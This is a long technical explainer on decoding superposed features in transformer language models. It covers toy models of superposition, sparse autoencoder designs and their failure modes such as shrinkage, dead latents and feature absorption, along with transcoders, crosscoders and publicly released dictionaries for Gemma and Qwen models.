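# Decoding superposed features in transformers: sparse dictionaries compared with structural analysis

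## Superposition, and two ways to decode it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from the numbers inside it. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them until the network predicts its data well, so nobody knows at the outset what each one stands for. A natural first step is to examine single neurons. This works in some image-recognition networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and others that respond to dog heads. Neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One neuron might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew.

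The most common explanation is superposition. On this account, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so any single neuron responds partly to several concepts. If that is right, the concepts are in the network, but researchers have to decode them. One family of methods trains a second, sparse model on the network's activations and reads the concepts from that model. The other analyzes the network's own neurons, attention heads and weights.

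### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. A lookup table supplies the starting vector, each layer adds another vector to it, and a final matrix turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel because it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have written so far, and does no processing itself.

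The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. One set of weights in a head determines which positions it draws on, and a separate set determines what it copies from them and in which direction it writes the copy. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

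An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works at one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, which measures how far the stream points in one direction. It then passes that sum through a nonlinear function, and the result is the neuron's activation. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then adds another direction, scaled by its activation, back into the stream. "Activations" is also used more loosely for all the vectors a network computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed after training.

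Because layers only add to the residual stream, the direct effect of an early neuron on a later one is easy to compute. It is the inner product of the direction the first neuron writes and the direction the second reads, and is called a virtual weight.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

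The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special status. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves identically. Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what a neuron responds to than what the 512th entry of the residual stream means.

### Features, and three claims about them

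A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the model to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. This definition is loose, and attempts to make it precise have had little success. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, a concept that humans understand, would exclude, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model discovers before any chemist does. They settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

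A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims that can be true or false independently.

The first claim is that features are directions. An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The claim probably fails for some features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work that found days, months and years laid out in circles, which take two dimensions each. The claim also doesn't specify how many features there are, so a network with a hundred dimensions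 and fifty perpendicular feature directions would satisfy it.

Superposition gets its name from the claim that features outnumber dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. The overlap can be slight, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that a network has more features than dimensions. If two features sit on two neurons, one each, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular. Shi and colleagues also cite models in which random initial weights, together with the usual pressures of training, produced polysemantic neurons even though every feature could have had its own dimension. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),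 a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without it. By late 2026 some researchers denied that trained networks have superposition at all.

The remaining claim is that features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most are not part of a sentence describing music. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes active features as far fewer than neurons, and neurons as far fewer than features. Features need to overlap because they far outnumber the neurons, and the overlap is workable because so few of them are active at once.

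How workable superposition is depends mostly on how many features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies the case where one fixed linear map must recover every feature to within a set error. If the number of features active at once stays constant, the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its width. But the width needed grows roughly with the square of the number active at once.

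### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows the mechanism. Put three features in a two-dimensional space, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two of them is −0.5. The network stores the feature values x₁, x₂, x₃ as the single vector h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read a feature back, take the inner product of h with that feature's direction and apply a ReLU. For the first feature this gives

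reading of x₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃)

and the other two work the same way. With each feature either absent (0) or present (1), there are four cases:

| Active features | Stored vector h | Inner products | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (½, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

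When one feature is active, the readout is exact, because the overlap makes the other two readings negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two are equally active, each partly cancels the other, and both are read at half strength. If their strengths differ, the weaker one can be lost. For example, values of 1 and 0.2 are read as 0.9 and 0. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is zero, the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues, who use this arrangement as a worked example, note that no decoder could tell these two cases apart.

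So the scheme makes errors only when features coincide, which happens less often when features are sparse. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative without overlap is to give two features perpendicular directions, read those two exactly, and guess the third at its average value, which gives an expected error of p(1 − p). The two schemes have equal error at p = ⅓. When each feature is present half the time, overlap is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. When each is present one time in a hundred, overlap has an error of about 0.00015 against 0.0099, some 65 times less. Overlap is better for rare features because its error shrinks roughly with the square of p, while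 the error from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p.

The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile here. Without it, a single active feature produces two false readings of −0.5, so there is an error whenever any feature is active. For small p, this error is about 1.5p, which is worse than dropping the third feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU also matters when two features are stored in opposite directions along one line. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout then explains only half of each feature's variation at any level of sparsity, while a ReLU readout approaches all of it as the features become rare. A linear test can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores and can recover.

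### What the toy models of 2022 showed

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to studies of word embeddings done before 2022. That year, a paper by Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, made the idea prominent and showed that ordinary training can produce superposition without anyone designing it in.

Their networks did little more than the example above. The input was a list of made-up feature values, each zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. A matrix W mapped the list into fewer dimensions. The network then approximated the original list by applying the transpose of W, adding an adjustable constant called a bias, and applying a ReLU. Training determined each feature's direction by minimising the squared error, with some features weighted as more important than others.

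With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

- When features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap positively, by about 0.31, and a ReLU alone does not remove the resulting interference. The trained networks had a slightly negative bias that pushed this small interference below zero. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU did not store more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

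The paper explains these outcomes as a trade-off between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. When the network had one dimension for two features, it either dropped the second, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, and small changes in sparsity or importance could abruptly switch the network from one arrangement to another.

The authors then trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got. For feature i this is

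Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. In the three-direction example it comes to 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The measured values did not spread out evenly. They clustered at ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖, which are the values for tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. Features that tended to occur together ended up perpendicular where there was room and side by side where there wasn't, while features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

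A further experiment tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. The network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons, although the straightforward solution takes two neurons per feature. When the features were common, each neuron responded to only one. As the features became rarer, a few neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did. The mixed stage closely resembles real networks, where both kinds of neuron often occur in the same layer.

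The basic results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research and at DeepMind reproduced them before publication, although the Redwood group found that the boundaries between regimes moved considerably with a different nonlinear function. But these were toy models, and the experimenters supplied the surplus of features and the sparsity themselves. The experiments therefore show what training does under those conditions, not whether language meets them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometry and suspected that parts of it were "too elegant to be true".

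### The two families, and what would count as decoding

The same paper listed three ways to deal with superposition. The first was to build networks without it. A penalty on activations achieved this in the toy models but increased the error, and the authors expected a large loss of performance in a serious language model. The second was to leave the network alone and work out afterwards which directions its features occupy. The third was to change the network just enough to make those directions easier to find.

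Dictionary methods decode superposed features after the fact. Standard techniques for finding structure in data, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real. Dictionary methods use sparsity to get around this limit. They fit a second model, with many more directions than dimensions, to a large number of activation vectors. This model is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few active entries of its large dictionary. The entries are called latents, because calling them features would assume that they match the original model's features, which still has to be shown. In an early test, the research company Conjecture made artificial data from twice as many known directions as dimensions, and a simple SAE recovered the directions almost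 completely. The results on a small language model's activations looked different enough that the researchers wanted further experiments before drawing conclusions.

Structural analysis studies the model's own components and weights, without fitting a second model to the activations. Its simplest form tries to establish what each neuron and attention head responds to and what it does. A more ambitious form splits the weight matrices into simpler pieces that sum to the original matrices. A typical piece is a rank-one subcomponent, which reads one direction and writes one direction, as a neuron does, but need not align with any neuron or head.

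The two families of methods need different kinds of evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, the activations contain some information about a feature. At the second, a decoder can read the feature's value accurately. The third level requires recovering the feature's actual direction, the fourth requires replacing the activations with their reconstruction without disturbing the model's behaviour, and the fifth requires changing behaviour in the expected way by intervening on the feature. At the highest level, the account correctly predicts the model's behaviour in cases that were not used to construct the account.

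For a dictionary, the difficulty starts at the third level. A good reconstruction shows that some set of sparse directions fits the data, but several sets may fit about equally well. The dictionary decodes the model only if its latents match directions the model uses and later layers respond to them as we would expect from their labels.

Structural analysis has the advantage that neurons and weights are certainly part of the model. But an explanation also requires that a person can describe these parts, that only a few of them matter on any given input, and that switching off the supposedly irrelevant ones doesn't change the output.

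Overlap also causes problems for this family of methods. Suppose a later neuron in the three-direction example reads along w₁ to detect the first feature. The virtual weight from the second feature to that neuron is then −0.5, even if the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than on one example at a time. Anyone reading the weights has to distinguish interference weights from the connections the model relies on.

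Some methods combine the two approaches. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers replace MLP layers with transcoders and keep the model's attention heads and residual stream. The direct connection from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later one is then the product of two factors, the first latent's activation on the given input and a fixed number computed from the transcoders' weights. This number describes the original model only as well as the transcoders imitate its MLP layers.

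## Training a sparse dictionary on a model's activations

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers choose one place in a language model, run a lot of text through the model and record the activation vectors at that place. They decide how many latents the dictionary should have and roughly how many may be active at once, then train the autoencoder to rebuild the recorded vectors. Afterwards they insert the rebuilt vectors into the model to see how much worse its predictions get, and try to label the latents. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

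### Choosing a site and collecting activations

Sparse dictionaries are usually trained on activations from the residual stream after a layer, the output of an MLP layer or the output of an attention layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They reasoned that a late layer should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

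Studies disagree about which site is easiest to rebuild. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that inserting a rebuilt residual stream into Google's Gemma 3 models hurt predictions more than inserting a rebuilt MLP or attention output. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that attention outputs gave the worst results on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The two groups recorded attention at different points, one before the layer's final matrix and the other after it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

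The text used to train a dictionary usually resembles the model's own training data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues had the models answer real user prompts, then fine-tuned existing dictionaries on the resulting conversations. The amount of text varies a lot. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 500 million tokens by default, while the GPT-4 dictionary used 40 billion.

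The typical length of activation vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Before training, most groups therefore multiply all the vectors from a layer by one constant, chosen to bring their typical length to a standard value. A given sparsity penalty then has about the same effect at every layer.

Outliers are a harder problem. Many models produce a few enormous activations, often at the first token of a text, and squared error gives these far more weight than anything else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten open models lay along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well can therefore score well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance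 outside that direction unexplained.

The common remedy for a dominant direction in the activations is to drop the first token or filter out very long vectors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that first tokens made training unstable. Dropping the first token cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan instead remove the direction before training and add it back to the dictionary's output. At equal sparsity, this reduced the remaining error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

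### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let h be an activation vector with d entries, and let the dictionary have m latents, where m is usually several times d. The standard design comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is the direction along which one latent reads the input. The vector b is a learned offset that is subtracted from the input and added back to the output. The vector c holds one constant per latent, which shifts the point at which that latent switches on. The vector z lists the activations of all m latents, most of which should be zero.

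The second line is the decoder. The matrix D has one column per latent, and these columns are the candidate feature directions. The rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of the columns, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus the offset.

The loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors plus a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the average loss small.

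Training can lower this loss without making the activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every column of D halves the penalty and leaves ĥ unchanged. Most groups prevent this by fixing each column's length at one. Anthropic's procedure for its Claude 3 Sonnet model instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) still uses that procedure, on models that control robots.

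Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but they penalise the sum of the latents' activations instead because L0 changes only in jumps. A small change to the weights usually leaves L0 unchanged, so it gives training no useful gradient. The sum changes smoothly, but penalising it distorts the latents' activation values.

### Shrinkage, and the designs that avoid it

Suppose one feature is present with a true value of 1, and its latent already has the right direction. With λ = 0.2, the loss as a function of the latent's activation z is

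(1 − z)² + 0.2z

If the correct reading is 1 and the latent reads z, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z has slope −2(1 − z) + 0.2, which is zero at z = 0.9. The loss there is 0.19, against 0.20 at z = 1. Training therefore settles on a reading that is too low, with no gain in sparsity, because the latent is active either way. In general, a true value of a becomes a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Weak features shrink the most proportionally. With λ = 0.2, a value of 0.3 loses a third of its size and a value of 0.1 becomes zero.

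Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this shrinkage to using the same encoder to determine which latents are on and how strongly. The penalty is necessary for the first task but only harms the second. Their Gated SAE computes two values for each latent along the same direction. The first determines whether the latent is on, and the penalty applies only to this value. The second estimates the latent's strength. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, a third loss term trains the first value by using it to reconstruct the activation vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step takes up to 50% more compute, but the Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE for similar accuracy. As Shi and colleagues note, most of that gain came from better directions, so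 rescaling an ordinary SAE's activations after training would not recover it.

A JumpReLU dictionary learns a threshold for each latent, leaves readings above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. An ordinary ReLU can suppress interference of up to 0.3 only by subtracting 0.3 from every reading, which lowers a genuine reading of 1 to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the same interference and leaves the genuine reading at 1. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. Because the jump has no usable gradient, they used a substitute that treats it as a steep slope within a narrow band around the threshold.

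Gao and colleagues' TopK dictionary keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, with no sparsity penalty. The researcher can therefore set L0 directly, which saves a lot of tuning and makes dictionaries easy to compare. But a comma gets as many latents as a word that carries a lot of context. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so k becomes the average number per token.

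Published comparisons have no clear winner. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK beat the ReLU design and roughly matched Gated. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU did best on Gemma 2 9B. The studies differ in dictionary size, how they measure accuracy, and how they treat latents that stop firing, all of which affect the ranking.

The old L1 penalty also makes dictionaries more reproducible when one direction dominates the activations, an advantage researchers noticed only recently. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct such a direction with a single well-aligned latent or with several half-aligned ones whose other components cancel. Both give the same error, so chance determines which solution training finds. An L1 penalty favours the aligned latent, because half-aligned ones need larger activations to reconstruct the same direction. Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal hurt GPT-2's predictions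 most and looked for each of them in dictionaries trained from other random starting points. They found matches for 5.5% of the latents with TopK, 11.5% with JumpReLU, and all of them with ReLU and L1. Adding a modest L1 penalty to TopK raised the figure from about 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and accuracy by less than 1%. For models with large outliers, adding the penalty looks like a precaution with little downside.

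### Dictionary size and dead latents

Dictionaries typically have between 4 and 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. At a fixed L0, a larger dictionary reconstructs the activations more accurately. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls smoothly as the number of latents grows, and that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A dictionary with ten times as many latents needed about four times as many tokens to train fully.

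"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits a formula for reconstruction error that includes a term that adding latents does not reduce. With 32 active latents per token on GPT-4, this term is about a fifth of the variance. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the dictionary sizes trained, but it suggests that part of the activations does not consist of a few active directions.

Large dictionaries are hard to train because many latents stop firing during training. These dead latents get no gradient, so they can't recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Earlier, Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to point toward activation vectors that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues instead initialize each latent to read and write along the same direction, and add a loss term that trains dead latents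 to predict the remaining error. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

### Why latents split and absorb one another

An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible direction. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would be completely uninteresting. Accuracy and sparsity are proxies for the real aim, and optimising them leads to two well-known failures.

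Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Suppose a model represents animals with one main direction, plus a small extra component for each kind of animal. A small dictionary might have one latent for all animals and leave the extra components as error. A larger one can have separate latents for horses, dogs and fish, each including its own extra component. This reduces the error while still activating only one latent per animal. The narrower latents may be meaningful, but their number depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so it is a poor measure of how many concepts the model has.

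In feature absorption, the general latent survives but develops gaps. Let p be the direction for a parent concept, "animal", and c a perpendicular direction for a child concept, "dog", both of length one. A token about a horse produces the activation p. A token about a dog produces p + c, because every dog is an animal. Two different dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly:

| | Separate latents | Parent absorbed into child |
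|---|---|---|
| Columns of D | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Active on a horse | animal = 1 | animal = 1 |
| Active on a dog | animal = 1, dog = 1 | dog = √2 |
| L0 on a dog | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on a dog | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary uses one fewer active latent on every dog and loses no accuracy, so both an L0 and an L1 penalty favour it. TopK has no such penalty, but it can use the freed slot to reduce error elsewhere. An ordinary encoder can implement this scheme. The animal latent reads along p − c, which gives 1 for a horse and 0 for a dog, and the dog latent reads along √2c, which gives 0 for a horse and √2 for a dog.

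The result is an animal latent that does not activate on dogs. A researcher who looks at its top-activating texts will see horses, cats and fish, label it "animals", and then miss every dog when using it as a detector. This merging works only because the child feature c always implies the parent feature p. If c sometimes occurred without p, the merged latent would add p to the reconstruction where it does not belong, and the error would rise. Training for sparsity can similarly merge two independent properties, such as a colour and a shape, into one latent for the combination.

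Matryoshka dictionaries discourage absorption by training the first few latents to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest group contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent does not fire on a dog, that group leaves a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent fires at 1. On Gemma 2 2B, according to Shi and colleagues, this design cut a standard absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity but explained two percentage points less of the variance. The score measures how often a latent for a word's first letter fails on particular words. The design is less effective at preventing absorption when parent and child latents are in the same group, and researchers impose the nesting without knowing whether the model's concepts are arranged that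 way. In tests on models trained on board games, where the true features are known, Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than the others.

### A learned encoder or a classical solver

Mathematicians developed algorithms for fitting sparse dictionaries long before anyone applied such dictionaries to language models. These algorithms find the active latents by search, which is often more accurate than using a learned encoder. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, two features with value 1 give the stored vector w₁ + w₂, and a ReLU readout gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. No choice of encoder weights fixes this, because a row that gives 1 for both w₁ and w₁ + w₂ must be perpendicular to w₂. The same argument with w₁ + w₃ shows that the row must also be perpendicular to w₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

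Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard search algorithm, gets the right answer if it is restricted to positive values. It picks the column that best matches the vector, subtracts what that column explains, picks the column that best matches the remainder, and refits all the chosen values together. Here it picks w₁ and w₂ and finds that both values are 1. The usual version also allows negative values, so it would pick w₃ with a value of −1 and stop, because w₁ + w₂ equals −w₃. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cites several studies in which replacing a trained SAE's encoder with such a search improved the reconstruction.

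Bricken and colleagues still preferred the learned encoder, partly because it was faster on billions of vectors. They also worried that iterative solvers might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. In the example, a later neuron that reads along w₁ also gets 0.5, so the more accurate answer is arguably less faithful to the model.

The argument from speed has since weakened. KSVD, a twenty-year-old algorithm, alternates between finding the few columns that best rebuild each vector and improving the columns while holding those assignments fixed. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab estimated that a straightforward version would take over 30 days on language-model activations, and reduced this to eight minutes. The resulting dictionaries were competitive with SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark. The researchers suggest that such different methods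 may reach similar scores because both are near the limit of what is possible. The scores may also be similar because both methods optimize for sparse reconstruction and so share the weaknesses of that aim. A better solver would not fix absorption, because the absorbing dictionary in the table above is already an exact solution.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point. To follow a computation from layer to layer, researchers also need to get through the MLP layers between those points. Transcoders serve this purpose. Their encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but h is now the vector entering an MLP layer, and the target is that layer's output:

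loss = ‖MLP(h) − ĥ‖² + sparsity penalty

Some of what an MLP layer does is close to linear, and using latents for that part is wasteful. A skip transcoder handles it by adding Wh to the output, where W is a single learned matrix. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, this improved accuracy at every level of sparsity. However, W isn't constrained to be sparse, so it is harder to describe than a short list of latents.

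It is unclear how much accuracy transcoders give up compared with SAEs. The study that introduced them to language models found that they matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 and two other small models. In the first Gemma Scope release, they were worse than SAEs at all six layers compared. Shi and colleagues point out that both groups named uneven tuning as a possible cause.

Many features also persist over several layers, and separate dictionaries have to relearn them at each one. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at several layers, and its loss sums the squared errors across them. In the version used for Gemma 3, each latent reads from a single layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so later activations cannot help explain earlier ones. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLP outputs. It produces smaller graphs of the steps behind an individual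 answer than separate transcoders do, but its decoder grows steeply with the number of layers. In a 20-layer model, first-layer latents need 20 sets of decoder columns, second-layer latents need 19, and so on, for a total of 210 sets instead of 20. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and started from trained single-layer dictionaries to save time.

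### Inserting the reconstruction and labelling the latents

After training, researchers run the model with ĥ in place of h and measure how much worse it predicts text. A popular score, loss recovered, is 100% if the predictions get no worse and 0% if they get as bad as they would with h replaced by zeros. This score can make a dictionary look much better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with it inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison with a smaller compute budget more natural.

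Variance explained can also be a poor measure of this damage. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. Some groups therefore train for the predictions directly, by minimising the difference between the model's output with h and with ĥ. Shi and colleagues describe a case where an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction that hardly affected the output, while a dictionary trained partly on the output used two. However, training only on the output can produce different latents each time, and the model may compute the same output in a different way. McDougall and colleagues compromise by training on reconstruction first and adding the output term in a short final phase for selected dictionaries.

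The latents start out unlabelled. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides labelling methods into two kinds. Most use inputs. A person or a language model describes what the texts that most strongly activate a latent have in common. Others use outputs, comparing the latent's column with the model's output matrix to find which next tokens the latent makes more likely. To score a label, McDougall and colleagues show it to a language model with a shuffled set of texts and ask which ones activate the latent.

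Scores for how well a label describes a latent can be too high. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scored well under an earlier method. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the model uses the latent's direction, which requires separate tests.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, first ruled out the alternative of building networks without superposition, which the toy-model paper of 2022 had suggested. They forced neurons to fire very rarely, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simple case shows why. One neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features occur one at a time, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires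 for the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

*Towards Monosemanticity* trained an ordinary transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, then decoded it. The paper recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion data points and fitted dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents to them. Most of its analysis concerned one dictionary with 4,096 latents.

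The latent that *Towards Monosemanticity* examines in most detail responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. That share rose from 25% at the latent's lowest activations to 98% at its highest. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic. No single neuron behaved similarly; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A dictionary fitted to a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a latent whose activity correlated with the first latent's at 0.91.

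They acknowledged picking examples that were easy to check. The Arabic latent failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead. The absorption example would lead us to expect this kind of pattern. They found no single measure of whether a dictionary was good, and relied on a mixture of manual inspection, error, how often latents fired, and tests on toy models.

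A second team published very similar work at about the same time. *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by one of its members, describes the differences. This team trained its dictionaries on the residual stream of two small open models with 6 and 24 layers, using 10 million tokens instead of 8 billion. It used the same direction to encode and decode each latent, and did nothing about dead latents. The team still found interpretable latents, which is good evidence that the basic result does not depend on these details.

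Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were alive. The GPT-4 dictionary that followed in June 2024 had fewer than half as many latents but more live ones, because of the measures against dead latents. These projects showed that the training procedure works on large models, but neither dictionary's size measures how many features its model has.

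### Open dictionaries and current practice

Training dictionaries for every layer of a model is expensive, so most researchers use ones that others have released. The largest collections cover two families of open models:

| Models | Date | Dictionaries | Type and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, mainly 2B and 9B | July 2024 | More than 400 SAEs, at three sites in every layer | JumpReLU, over 30 million latents in total |
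| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | December 2025 | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, plus crosscoders over four layers | JumpReLU, mostly 16,000 to 1 million latents each |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | May 2026 | SAEs on the residual stream after every layer | TopK, 32,000 to 128,000 latents each |
| Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B, 4B and part of 8B | June 2026 | SAEs, at three sites per layer in the two smaller models | JumpReLU, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each for the 1.7B model |

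Google DeepMind (2024) warned that many of the latents in its first collection probably overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen3 models, and open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (B stands for billions of parameters).

Training recipes have converged on much of the procedure. The Gemma 3 dictionaries combine a JumpReLU encoder with Matryoshka training. Their sparsity penalty grows with the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target, so it pushes L0 towards the target from above or below. A second penalty discourages latents that fire very often, and in its strongest form it eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps TopK, with 50 or 100 active latents, along with Gao and colleagues' extra loss term, and reports almost no dead latents.

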